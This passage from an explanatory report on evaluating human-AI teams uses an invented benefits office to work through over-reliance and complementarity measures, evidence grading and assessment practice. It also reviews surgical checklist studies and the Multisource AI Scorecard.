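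The office should pass or fail the item about catching errors based on how people behave. The surveys and interviews are for finding out why it failed, or whether a pass depended on something temporary, such as people taking extra care during the week of the test.

### The reliance formulas, worked on 200 claims

To test the item, the office picks 200 past claims at random and has outside specialists investigate each one thoroughly. Ten caseworkers then decide 20 claims each at their normal pace, with the aid's recommendation visible. The numbers are invented.

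| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| The aid is wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The two kinds of reliance error have different denominators. Over-reliance is a share of the aid's wrong answers, and under-reliance is a share of its right ones:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%

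under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 10 ÷ 160 = 6.25%

Lee calls these "accept-on-wrong" and "reject-on-correct". Dividing by all 200 claims instead would give 14% and 5%, making the over-reliance look much milder than it is.

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. The caseworkers were right when they accepted a right answer or replaced a wrong answer with the right one:

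team accuracy = (150 + 12) ÷ 200 = 81%

The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right one. This is true here because the aid can recommend only "pay" or "refer". If it also suggested an amount, a caseworker could replace a wrong figure with another wrong one, so the tester would have to check every final decision against the specialists' answer.

Complementarity means that the person and the machine together do better than either does alone, so the team has to beat the better of the two:

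complementarity = team accuracy − the higher of the two accuracies alone

The aid alone is right on 80% of the claims. Suppose caseworkers alone are right on 70%, and caseworkers using the aid are right on 81%. Together they do one percentage point better than the aid alone.

### What the 200 claims show

The office fails its checklist item because the caseworkers caught 12 of the 40 errors, or 30%, and needed to catch 20. The true rate is uncertain with so few errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The caseworkers might still report high trust in the aid, and a manager who saw only the survey would think the team was working well.

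The interval is calculated as if the 40 errors were independent, but they aren't quite, because each caseworker encountered about four of them. If two caseworkers accepted everything while the others were careful, the result depends heavily on who took part. The tester should report each caseworker's count as well as the total, and treat the interval as somewhat too narrow.

Twenty catches out of 40 would have met the threshold, but the true catch rate could still easily have been 40%. To rule out a rate below half, as it might want to for decisions about people's income, the office would need 27 catches.

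The one-point gain is much weaker evidence than the failure. Caseworkers corrected 12 of the aid's errors and changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of two claims. A fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly about 83% of the time. Even if the true gain were one point, the office would need around 8,600 claims for an 80% chance of detecting it. Judging by this test, the team and the aid alone are about equally accurate.

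A supplier could accurately describe the same results as "the aid raises caseworkers' accuracy from 70% to 81%" without mentioning that the aid alone scored 80%.

More worryingly, the aid may have caused errors that caseworkers would not have made alone. If caseworkers alone are right on 70% of claims, and the 40 claims the aid got wrong are no harder for people than the rest, they should have got 28 of those 40 right without it. With the aid they got 12 right and accepted 28 errors. They would have made 12 of those errors anyway, so the aid may have caused the other 16. On the same assumption, a team that always followed whichever of the two was right would have decided 188 of the 200 claims correctly, or 94%. The actual team got 26 fewer right, because caseworkers accepted those 16 errors and rejected 10 of the aid's right answers.

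The assumption may well be false, because a claim with messy records is probably hard for everybody. To find out, the tester would have to ask caseworkers for a decision before they see the recommendation and then record whether they change it. Lee's formulas use such an initial decision and count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, so a tester can see how much the aid helps and how much it harms. But people who have already committed to an answer may rely less on the advice than they would at work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. The office could ask a small group of caseworkers for initial decisions and use the normal screen for the main test.

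The kind of error the team makes also matters. An accuracy figure weights a wrongful referral and a wrongful payment equally, although a wrongful referral leaves a claimant without money for weeks and a wrongful payment leaves the office trying to recover the money. If all 12 catches were wrongful referrals and all 10 spoiled answers were wrongful payments, the office might reasonably think its caseworkers had helped a lot. The tester should therefore fill in the table separately for each kind of recommendation.

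A threshold on over-reliance needs a second measure alongside it, because caseworkers could meet the threshold by rejecting every recommendation. They would catch all 40 errors but also reject all 160 right answers. Lee's "reliance slope" accounts for this by subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones. In the test, the slope is 93.75% − 70%, or about 24 points. Accepting everything, rejecting everything or deciding by coin toss would all give a slope of about zero, so the caseworkers can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but far from reliably.

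### Comparing people alone, AI alone and the team

The 70% for caseworkers alone was an assumption, and an assessor would need to measure it. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working as a team. The aim, as quoted in Michael Peck's report on the request, was to find out whether human-AI teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The system would let human experts assess performance, workload and usability in all three cases.

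The unit issued the call with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). An evaluation harness is software that connects to an AI model, runs it through tests and reports the scores. This one would have to accept any company's model without favouring any, and simulate poor networks and attacks by hostile AI.

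Companies also had to propose methods for writing the tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the tests would have to meet some of the same requirements as the benefits office's items, such as being valid, reliable and hard to game. They would also need clear scoring rules, fair baselines, and the ability to distinguish levels of performance.

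The call sets a sensible standard, but it is only a request for proposals, so it provides no evidence about how teams perform. Complementarity also shouldn't be the only reason to keep a person involved. The benefits office might want a caseworker to decide because claimants are entitled to a human decision, even if she adds nothing to accuracy. The office should then give that as its reason rather than claim that she improves accuracy.

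Many published comparisons leave out part of the design. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines in one exercise produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. These figures compare machines with people, so they don't show what the two achieve together. The number of options also matters less to a commander than having one good option.

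For a fair comparison in the benefits office, people alone, the aid alone and the team should all decide claims of the same difficulty. The simplest way to ensure this is to assign claims at random. The aid is easy to test because it can decide every claim without getting tired or remembering the last one, so most of the pitfalls involve testing people.

If caseworkers decide 100 claims alone on Monday and 100 with an AI aid on Tuesday, they may do better on Tuesday just because they have had a day's practice. They would also remember any claims that appeared twice. The usual remedy is to use different claims each day and have half the caseworkers start with the aid. However, people who start with the aid may learn from it, for instance by noticing that it flags old addresses, and then do better without it than they otherwise would. Using separate groups of caseworkers avoids this, but it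 takes more people, and with only five in each group, one unusually good caseworker can change the result.

**Time.** A caseworker who has ten minutes for each claim in the test will catch more errors than one who has three minutes and twenty seconds at work. The test should use the pace that managers plan to set. If they plan to cut the time from ten minutes once the aid arrives, the people tested without the aid should still have ten, because the office is choosing between the old arrangement and the new one. A further test that gives everyone the same time could then separate the effect of the aid from the effect of having less time.

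**Skilled crews.** Organisations tend to send keen, experienced people to tests. They probably catch more errors than their colleagues would, so the test understates over-reliance. They may also need the aid less, in which case the test understates how much it would help a novice. In the Air Force's exercises, operators work on the same floor as the industry developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. This helps improve a tool quickly, but the people who use it later won't be able to ask its developer a question across the room. The benefits office should choose its ten caseworkers by lot from a pool that includes new staff and people who dislike the aid.

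**Rare errors.** The 200 claims contained 40 errors because the aid was wrong one time in five. If it were wrong one time in 100, the same test would contain about two errors. Caseworkers who caught both would have a perfect score, but their true detection rate could be as low as 34%. Collecting 40 errors would take about 4,000 claims, or 100 working days for one caseworker reviewing 40 a day.

Testers can plant errors to save time, but if one recommendation in five is wrong, people will become suspicious and check more than they would at work. This is the opposite of the fading attention that Bainbridge described. It is better to mix invented claims with planted errors into ordinary work over several months, at close to the real error rate. This takes longer, but it measures how well staff catch errors in their normal work. The office would have to tell staff that it does this and make sure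 it never pays an invented claim.

Some failures are too rare even for this. For situations the system can't handle, the National Academies committee describes measuring how long a person takes to recover control after being out of the loop, while the machine was doing the work. The office could turn the aid off halfway through a busy morning and measure how long its caseworkers take to return to their old accuracy. Caseworkers who had relied on the aid for two years might take much longer than the office expects.

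Test conditions can also be unrealistically tidy. The committee cites a system for detecting eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. In the benefits office, such conditions would be clean scans, a quiet room and no telephone.

Measuring the team takes time, and military AI is under pressure to move quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that a Pentagon rule to adopt frontier models, the most capable AI models, within 30 days of release leaves less time for evaluation. An automated test harness could rerun the AI-alone tests on a new model overnight, but people need time to learn how the model behaves before anyone can fairly judge how they work with it. Testers may therefore measure the new model thoroughly but reuse old results for the team.

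### IDA's metrics for the team itself

The three-way comparison can show that a team does badly without showing why. It can also give a good score to a team with a serious weakness. IDA's 2021 metrics address both problems by measuring how the people and machines work together as well as what they achieve.

Wojton and colleagues use the example of a rescue team at a collapsed building. A drone looks for survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them out and brings them to a human medic. An assessor who counted only the people saved could miss that the drone often sent the robot to the wrong spot and that the robot found survivors nearby by chance. The team might therefore save fewer people at another building.

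They sort their metrics into three groups. There are 25 for the team, and further sets for the human and the machine separately.

| Group | What it covers | Examples of team metrics | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team brings to the work | How information flows, whether members' knowledge of the task is compatible, how clear and adaptable their roles are | Do the aid and the caseworkers count overtime as earnings in the same way? |
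| Interaction | How members work together during the task | Situational awareness, accuracy of the information passed on, intervention in each other's work, transfer of workload | How often do caseworkers override the aid, and how often are they right to? |
| Performance | What results | Success, timeliness, efficiency, robustness across different situations | How many claims does the team decide correctly in an hour, including the odd ones? |

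The interaction metrics are the most useful addition. Suppose one experienced caseworker doesn't trust the address records and phones every claimant the aid refers for an address mismatch. Her excellent results raise the office's score. The team would look healthy on the performance metrics, but the interaction metrics would show that the score depends on one person making up for bad records by hand, which the office would want to know before she retires.

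Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which intervening in a teammate's work improved performance up to a point and then damaged it. A checklist item such as "caseworkers override at least 10% of recommendations" would therefore be a mistake. Caseworkers in the 200-claim test would have met that target, since they rejected 22 recommendations (11%), but nearly half of those rejections were wrong.

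IDA recommends that measures be relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective. It also recommends assessing matching qualities in the human and the machine, so testers who measure the caseworker's attention and judgment would also measure how the aid processes information and reaches a decision. This is good advice because testers who examine only the human are likely to blame the human for whatever goes wrong.

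The set is too large for any office to measure in full. Besides the 25 team metrics, it covers individual qualities such as impulsiveness, working memory and physical fitness. It mostly gives definitions, without thresholds. An assessor would do better to start from a failure that worries her, such as errors nobody catches, and pick the two or three metrics that would reveal it.

Researchers haven't agreed on a set of benchmark metrics for human-machine teams. A review by Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), which first appeared in 2018 and informed IDA's work, found no such set. In 2022 the National Academies committee still hoped that researchers would converge on common ways to measure trust, mental models and explanations. Until they do, two offices can both report good teamwork but mean different things by it.

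### Measuring over time from logs

To reduce the burden, Lee's 2026 proposal calculates most measures from records a system could keep anyway: the person's initial decision, the AI's advice, the final decision, the times, and eventually the right answer. It groups the measures by what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, and what changed over time.

The last group adds the most to older sets of metrics. A single test shows how caseworkers behave in one week, but an office that calculates the reliance slope every month can see whether they are learning when to believe the aid. A rise from 24 points to 50 means they are learning. If the slope then drops back after the supplier updates the aid, what they learned about the old version is no longer useful.

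Logs can also show whether people follow the office's own rules. Suppose the rules require a senior colleague to review any referral of a claimant who is in hospital. Lee would count the cases where the rule applied and nobody escalated. This count is better evidence of whether those reviews happen than the written rule, which shows only that someone considered the need for them.

Two of the formulas need correcting before they go into a checklist. The "near-miss rate" is meant to capture high-risk errors that the team narrowly avoided, but it counts every high-risk case in which the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. A team that catches 30 of 40 high-risk errors would therefore have a higher near-miss rate than a team that catches 10, even though the first team is much safer. The office should divide the number of high-risk errors caught by the total number of high-risk errors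 and treat a high figure as good.

A subtler fault of the "calibration gap" is that it can give overconfident people a better score than well-calibrated ones. It is meant to measure how far people's confidence departs from their accuracy, and it averages the absolute difference between their stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. A caseworker who says she is 80% sure of every decision and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her gap is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A colleague with the same accuracy who is always 100% sure has a gap of only 0.20. The usual way to avoid this is to group decisions by stated confidence and check whether, for example, about 80% of the "80% sure" decisions were right.

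Lee presents the scheme as a starting point that still needs testing in particular fields. Its main practical difficulty is that people often learn the right answer late or never. The benefits office may not learn for months that it wrongly paid a claim. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases, or using substitute measures such as how often people disagree with the AI.

Sampling is much safer, because a falling rate of disagreement could mean that the aid has improved, that caseworkers have learned when to rely on it, or that they have stopped reading the claims. If outside specialists re-decided 50 randomly chosen claims a month, the office would have 600 checked claims after a year. At the error rate in the 200-claim test, the aid would have given a wrong recommendation on about 120 of them, three times as many as in the original test.

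## Carrying out the assessment

Now that the benefits office has checklist items and ways to measure its caseworkers, an assessor chooses the items that apply, decides who should answer each one, collects the evidence, and holds a meeting to settle the answers. A mistake at any step can waste well-written items.

### Choosing the items and who answers them

A general checklist will include items that don't suit the system. When McDermott and colleagues prepared interviews about the Army planning tool, they kept only the six of their ten themes most relevant to what the tool would do. The benefits office could drop an item that requires the aid to show its progress through a long task, because the aid compares a claim with the records in seconds.

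Whoever drops an item from the checklist should write down the reason before anyone has seen the evidence. Otherwise the office could drop an item because the aid was going to fail it. The only good reason to drop an item is that it doesn't apply. If the equal-treatment item would take 27 weeks to test, the office may have to wait for the result, but the item should stay on the list, marked "not tested".

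Each item should go to someone who has seen the behaviour it describes. Caseworkers know how long an override takes, claimants know whether they understood the letter about their referral, and the supplier knows what the logs record. A form addressed to "the organisation" will probably go to the head of the office, who may know little about any of these.

### MITRE's evaluation interview

Users of an existing system can rate it high, medium or low on each theme with MITRE's rating form. The form briefly defines each theme and gives an example, such as a navigation app that tells the driver it is changing the route because of an accident ahead. For each theme, users also say what the system does well and what it should do better. At the end, they circle the three capabilities that matter most for that system.

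In July 2017, McDermott and colleagues tried the form on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles at once. US military laboratories had developed the prototype with partners from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The operator calls a "play", a ready-made plan for a group of vehicles, and software agents work out the details.

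| Theme | What worked | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A green progress bar showed what the agent was working on, such as "retrieving routes". | Plays that the system started by itself just appeared, and the operator had to find out why. The agent also didn't explain why it could not meet an operator's preferences. |
| Directability | Operators could quickly pause, cancel or start a play. | Moving vehicles between plays, and cancelling and recalling plays, needed to be easier and faster. |
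| Adaptability | The system rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace. | A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed and corrected it. |

These findings are specific enough for a developer to act on, unlike a rating of "medium" for observability. They also need to be read together. For example, the suggested remedy for failed sensors was to let agents step in and notify the operator of the changes, but operators already struggled to understand what the system had started by itself. More automatic action could make this worse unless each notice gave a reason.

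McDermott and colleagues designed the form as a questionnaire, but in the pilot the answers became shorter and less useful as people worked through it. They concluded that an interview works better. People can say more when they don't have to write every word, and the interviewer can follow up. If an operator wants available vehicles to stand out more on the display, for instance, the interviewer can ask what that might look like.

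This lesson comes from one pilot, and the guide doesn't report how many people answered or compare the two formats on similar groups. It is still easy to believe, since two open questions on every theme require a lot of writing. An office that can't interview everyone could vary the order of the themes, so that the same ones don't always come last, when respondents are tired.

The form also worked when members of the project team filled it in, based on watching operators use the system. This is a reasonable fallback when few operators are available. However, an observer can report that an operator cancelled a play but may not know that she cancelled it because she misread the screen.

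An assessor can follow up such remarks with a test. To check the remark that plays just appeared, she could start 20 plays in a simulation and count how often the operator can explain within ten seconds why the play started.

### Collecting and grading the evidence

The assessor should send out the evidence before the meeting, because people who arrive without it will rely on memory and on whoever sounds most confident. Each participant should also write down an answer to every item before hearing anyone else's. A caseworker who has already written "no" will find it harder to go along with a manager who says "yes".

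The evidence will vary in strength, so the assessor should grade it. A simple scale runs from an unsupported statement to a test under realistic conditions. The table applies such a scale to the slow override form, using the item "At least 90% of overrides take under 30 seconds". The figures are invented.

| Grade | Evidence | For the override item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assertion | The supplier says that an override takes a few seconds. |
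| 1 | Document | The manual describes a form with three fields. |
| 2 | Demonstration | The supplier's trainer completes an override in 12 seconds while the assessor watches. |
| 3 | Controlled test | Ten caseworkers, chosen by lot, each complete five overrides in a training room. They finish 47 of the 50 in time. |
| 4 | Realistic test | Logs from a busy month show that 61% of overrides took under 30 seconds. |

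The aid appears to pass until the last row. In the training room, nobody was on the telephone, and the caseworkers didn't have to look up a reason code for an unusual claim. Even the logs may overstate the aid's performance if they leave out people who started the form and gave up, so the assessor should count abandoned forms as failures.

The grade measures the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the system. A bad system can have a high grade if a strong test showed its faults, and an excellent one may have a low grade because only a manual supports it. Weak evidence can be enough to fail an item. For example, if the supplier's own trainer needed two minutes for every override, a month of logs would add little.

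The office should decide in advance what grade each item needs. It should require grade 3 or 4 for any item about a failure that would leave claimants without money. A document may be enough to show that the office has named a person to receive complaints, though telephoning that person would be better.

### Recording the answers

Each item needs one of four answers:

- **Met:** the evidence is strong enough and the system reached the threshold.
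- **Not met:** the evidence shows that it fell short.
- **Not known:** somebody tested it, but the result could have gone either way, perhaps because the sample was too small.
- **Not tested:** nobody has tried.

People often merge the last three, or leave out the items without an answer. Suppose that of 20 items the aid meets 12 and fails two, one is "not known", and five are "not tested". The supplier could report that it met 12 of the 14 items with a clear result, or 86%. A critic could report 12 out of 20, or 60%. The head of the office needs to know which items failed and which were not tested, and neither percentage shows this. When "not met" and "not tested" are mixed up, people end up trying to repair items that only need testing, or testing items that already need repair.

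Assessors should also record disagreement among users. If eight caseworkers say they can tell why the aid referred a claim and two say they can't, a majority vote would record the item as met. The assessor should first ask what the two have in common. They may be the only ones who handle self-employed claimants, in which case the item is met for salaried claims but not for self-employed ones. If she can't find a reason, she should record both answers, who gave them and the evidence each side relied on.

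### Self-assessment, peer review and outside assessors

Self-assessment is inexpensive, and the people doing it know the system well. Caseworkers, for example, already know about the override form, which an outsider might not think to ask about at first. However, the managers who bought the aid will want it to pass, and staff may not want to contradict them.

In a peer review, people from another benefits office that uses a similar aid would carry out the assessment. They know which shortcuts staff take on a busy day, so they are harder to fool. But they may have stopped noticing problems that both offices share, and they may be lenient with colleagues who will review them next year.

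An outside assessor has the least reason to be lenient, provided the office can't replace her after a bad report. But she has to learn the work first, and she may see only what people show her. She also costs the most, so an office is likely to hire her for no more than a few days.

Most organisations would probably do best to assess themselves on every item and have an outsider recheck some of the answers. The outsider should always recheck the items that could stop the aid from being used, because a random sample can easily miss a single bad answer. Rechecking five of 20 answers at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one wrong answer if four are wrong, but only a 25% chance if one is wrong. The random sample is still useful because staff who don't know which answers the outsider will check have a reason to be careful with all of them.

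### What stops people using a checklist

An assessment also depends on people being willing to raise problems. Madaio and colleagues investigated this with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers held 14 interviews about how people dealt with unfair AI systems and what they wanted from a checklist. They also drafted a fairness checklist and revised it through two rounds of workshops with 38 people.

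In the workshops, participants attached notes to items they would change and put coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult. In the second round, they also reacted to storyboards of teams using a checklist well or badly.

Most fairness work turned out to depend on individuals who happened to care about it. Participants described several obstacles:

- **Speed.** "I get paid to go fast," said one, whose competitors released something every week.
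- **Social cost.** Without an official moment for raising concerns, a person who raised one became, in another's words, "this annoying squeaky wheel". Some feared for their careers.
- **Priority.** When time was short, teams first dropped work that was not part of an official process. Fairness also didn't improve the figures by which managers judged them.
- **Know-how.** Many teams didn't know how to consult the groups that a system might harm, or how to monitor fairness after release.

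A checklist could help most with the social difficulty of asking awkward questions because, like Smith's shared set of ethics, it gives people permission to ask them. One participant had seen this with accessibility (making products usable by disabled people). Teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but once the checks were established, they would hold a release back.

Participants also worried that a completed checklist would persuade people that a system was fair. One recalled that people had thought this way about software security checklists, and said "they were not good." Another expected teams to game any item that set a numerical target.

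Madaio and colleagues recommend fitting a checklist into the team's existing work, adding examples and guidance, and letting each team adapt it. They also recommend that leaders support the checklist and connect it to the organisation's goals. They advise against presenting it as a compliance exercise, so their own items use verbs such as "scrutinize" and "define" and contain no thresholds.

Without thresholds, an outsider has no agreed point at which to fail the system, so a team would need to add some before release.

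The study provides good evidence of the obstacles but much weaker evidence that a checklist would help overcome them. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. Participants were also imagining how a checklist would work in their teams. Madaio and colleagues planned to test theirs with teams but had not done so when they published.

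### What happened when surgeons adopted a checklist

Hospitals have measured patient outcomes after introducing checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, and a sponge count.

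*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for almost every hospital that performed surgery in Ontario, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

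| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 101 hospitals; 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Introduction | A local leader at each hospital, feedback on its weaknesses, and training | A government plan to publish each hospital's compliance, with no required team training |
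| Evidence of use | Researchers' records of six safety steps. Teams did all six for 34% of patients before and 57% after. | Hospitals' own reports, at 98% or more after June 2010 |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect a big effect. Its estimate for the odds of death ranges from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have helped a little but is very unlikely to have halved deaths.

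One explanation is that many teams in Ontario didn't really use the surgical checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued this in an editorial, reported in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. He pointed to a British study in which staff completed the pre-surgery checks in 55% of cases and the post-surgery checks in only 9%. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, teams fully completed it for 39% of operations. These figures make it unlikely that Ontario's hospitals had all reached 98%.

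Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole list. Urbach and colleagues think much of the difference comes from which patients got the full list rather than from completing it. Staff may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* supports this explanation, since compliance there was significantly lower in emergencies and on night shifts.

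Training may also have mattered. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had used some special programme or education to introduce the checklist, so if training explains the difference, the quality of the training must have differed.

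Another possibility is that the 2009 result was too optimistic. The eight hospitals knew they were in a study, and people often work better when they think somebody is watching. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but staff without an observer could still have known about the study. Neither study assigned the checklist at random, and Urbach and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist was effective.

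Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth were having eye operations. In the four richer hospitals of the 2009 study, complications clearly fell, but deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Having less to gain can't be the whole explanation, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients either.

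Leape also thought three months was too short for the checklist to have an effect. This is the least convincing explanation, because Haynes and colleagues started collecting their "after" data in the first week of use and still found a large improvement.

The dispute continued in a reply published by Longwoods, where Canadian supporters of the checklist objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions and said they feared the study would harm patients. They knew the subject well but were hardly neutral, since one had travelled across Canada to help hospitals adopt the checklist.

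For an AI assessor, the most useful figures come from one of the eight hospitals. Its staff already carried out all six safety steps for 94% of patients, and this rate barely changed after they began using the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. If the checklist caused the improvement, it must have worked through something other than those steps, such as the team's introductions and briefings, which Haynes and colleagues could not measure, and an assessor could not have identified the cause from a record of completed steps.

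### How assessments go wrong

Box-ticking means marking items as done without doing what they require. One sign is an almost perfect record, as in Ontario. Another is that people do the paperwork but skip the conversation. In an audit of one hospital, *Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* found fairly good compliance with the first part of the list, which is mostly documentation, and much lower compliance with the later parts, which require the team to talk. In the benefits office, signs might include 20 answers entered in five minutes or the same comment under every item.

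The remedy is to compare the ticks with an independent record. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared electronic records of gynaecological surgery with video from the operating room. An easier option for the benefits office is to pick three items marked "met" and ask to see the evidence that afternoon.

The office should also ask why people tick items without checking them, since the list itself may be the cause. Madaio and colleagues describe research that found airline pilots skipped items or ran several together when they thought another check covered them, and so missed critical actions. Manufacturers had often designed the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own way of working. The researchers recommended letting airlines customise the lists and having one pilot read each item while the other confirms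 it. In an assessment meeting, one person can similarly read each item while another shows the evidence.

Sometimes teams don't follow a checklist because of rank, and more training for junior staff would not help much if the surgeon doesn't want to stop for it. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that earlier interviews at a Croatian hospital had identified hierarchy within surgical teams as a main barrier, along with practical constraints. The researchers responded by bringing team leaders and managers into structured discussions about solutions.

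A team that uses a checklist too late can no longer act on the answers. Confirming the site of an operation, for example, is useful only before the first cut. In an AI project, the signs of late use are that the first answers are dated after the team signed the contract or finished the interface, and that no answer has changed the design. Madaio and colleagues propose attaching items to moments when the team already pauses, and they arranged their checklist by stage, from first idea to maintenance after release. Before signing the contract, the benefits office could decide who may overrule the aid, and it could test the override form before training staff.

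The last pause needs the most safeguards against being skipped. At the Tunisian hospital, teams most often left out the section at the end of the operation, when people want to leave. Madaio and colleagues' participants expected similar trouble with monitoring fairness after release. The office should therefore name the person who will do the later checks and put the dates in her calendar before the aid goes live. Compliance may also decline over time. At the Tunisian hospital, it reached 60% while staff were introducing the checklist and later fell to 29%.

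People who never use the system tend to give general answers that match the manual. A manager might write that "staff can override any recommendation" when the logs contain no overrides since March. To catch this, the form should record who is answering, how often they use the system and when they last saw the behaviour. If the answer is "never", the item should go to somebody else.

Consulting users is not always enough, because a system can also affect people who don't use it. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a crime prediction system, where researchers might consult the police but not people in the neighbourhoods the police will patrol. Similarly, assessors need evidence from claimants to answer a checklist item about them.

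Averaged scores can hide a serious failure. If the aid scores 100% on nine items and zero on the tenth, its average is 90%, even if the tenth item is whether anyone can switch it off. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received all six safety steps rose from 34% to 57% overall, but at one hospital it was zero both before and after. That hospital improved greatly on antibiotics and sponge counts, but its checks of patients' airways fell from 6% to zero.

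An assessor can prevent this by reporting every item separately and setting a minimum for each one that matters. She should also break the results down by office, shift and type of claim, but small groups will sometimes look bad by chance. At one of the eight hospitals, deaths rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, which means about seven patients instead of four. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone could produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals. If one group of caseworkers does badly, the assessor should collect more of their decisions before she blames the aid or the people.

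## Whether a good score means a good team

The benefits office could avoid all these mistakes and still have a checklist that doesn't predict how well its caseworkers and the aid will perform together. Ontario's hospitals, after all, reported almost perfect use of the surgical checklist, but deaths did not fall significantly. Researchers can test whether a checklist predicts results by building one version of a system that scores well on it and another that scores badly, then having people do the same work with each. A group led from Arizona State University did this with the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a graded checklist derived from the standards that US intelligence agencies set for their analysts.

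### Nine standards for analysts, applied to machines

A 2015 directive lists nine standards for intelligence reports. For example, analysts must describe how credible their sources are and explain the uncertainty in their conclusions. In 2019, a public-private working group supported by the Department of Homeland Security adapted the standards to AI systems. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) rate a system on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Their table includes ratings for two intelligence tools. One links chat messages to objects in surveillance video, and the other, WATCHMAN, searches and maps several years of documents about a region.

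| Criterion | What the system should do | Chat-to-video tool | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality of its sources, data and methods | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Show how uncertain its results are, and why | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | Separate the underlying information from its own conclusions | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Present other plausible results | 0 | 3 |
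| Customer relevance | Address what the user needs to know | 2 | 3 |
| Logical argumentation | Give clear reasoning without flaws | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | Explain why a result has changed or stayed the same | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgments and express them precisely | 3 | 2 |
| Visualisation | Use pictures where they make the result clearer | 2 | 3 |

The two tools scored 17 and 25 out of 27, but these totals don't show which tool is more useful. Blasch and colleagues think the chat-to-video tool is good enough despite scoring zero on one item, because people who report events as they happen have no time to consider alternatives.

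The ratings are sometimes poorly justified. WATCHMAN gets full marks for logic because it uses a particular family of statistical methods, but using those methods doesn't show that its conclusions follow from the evidence. Neither accuracy rating includes an error rate. Blasch and colleagues call the ratings notional, so treating them as a finished assessment would be unfair. But they also write that a new user who receives a scorecard with most of these ratings certified "could reasonably trust that the tool would meet their needs". That is a prediction about people using the tool, but most of the criteria concern what the system shows them rather than what they do with it.

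### A design method built on the scorecard

Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PADTHAI-MM*, turned the scorecard into a method for designing systems. Before it starts, a team talks to the people who do the work and finds a task that AI could help with. It then follows nine steps:

1. Decide what the system must do and how many errors are acceptable.
2. Set a target rating for each of the nine criteria.
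3. Think of features that could meet the targets.
4. Combine the features into mock-ups of the whole system.
5. Have people outside the team rate the mock-ups.
6. Revise the design, or go back to an earlier step.
7. Build working prototypes.
8. Have likely users do realistic tasks with the prototypes and rate them.
9. Decide whether to revise the system again or put it into service.

The researchers tried the method on READIT, a system that summarises text for intelligence analysts. They designed a high-scoring version, with extra information about the data and the AI, and a low-scoring version, with only what an analyst needed to do the task.

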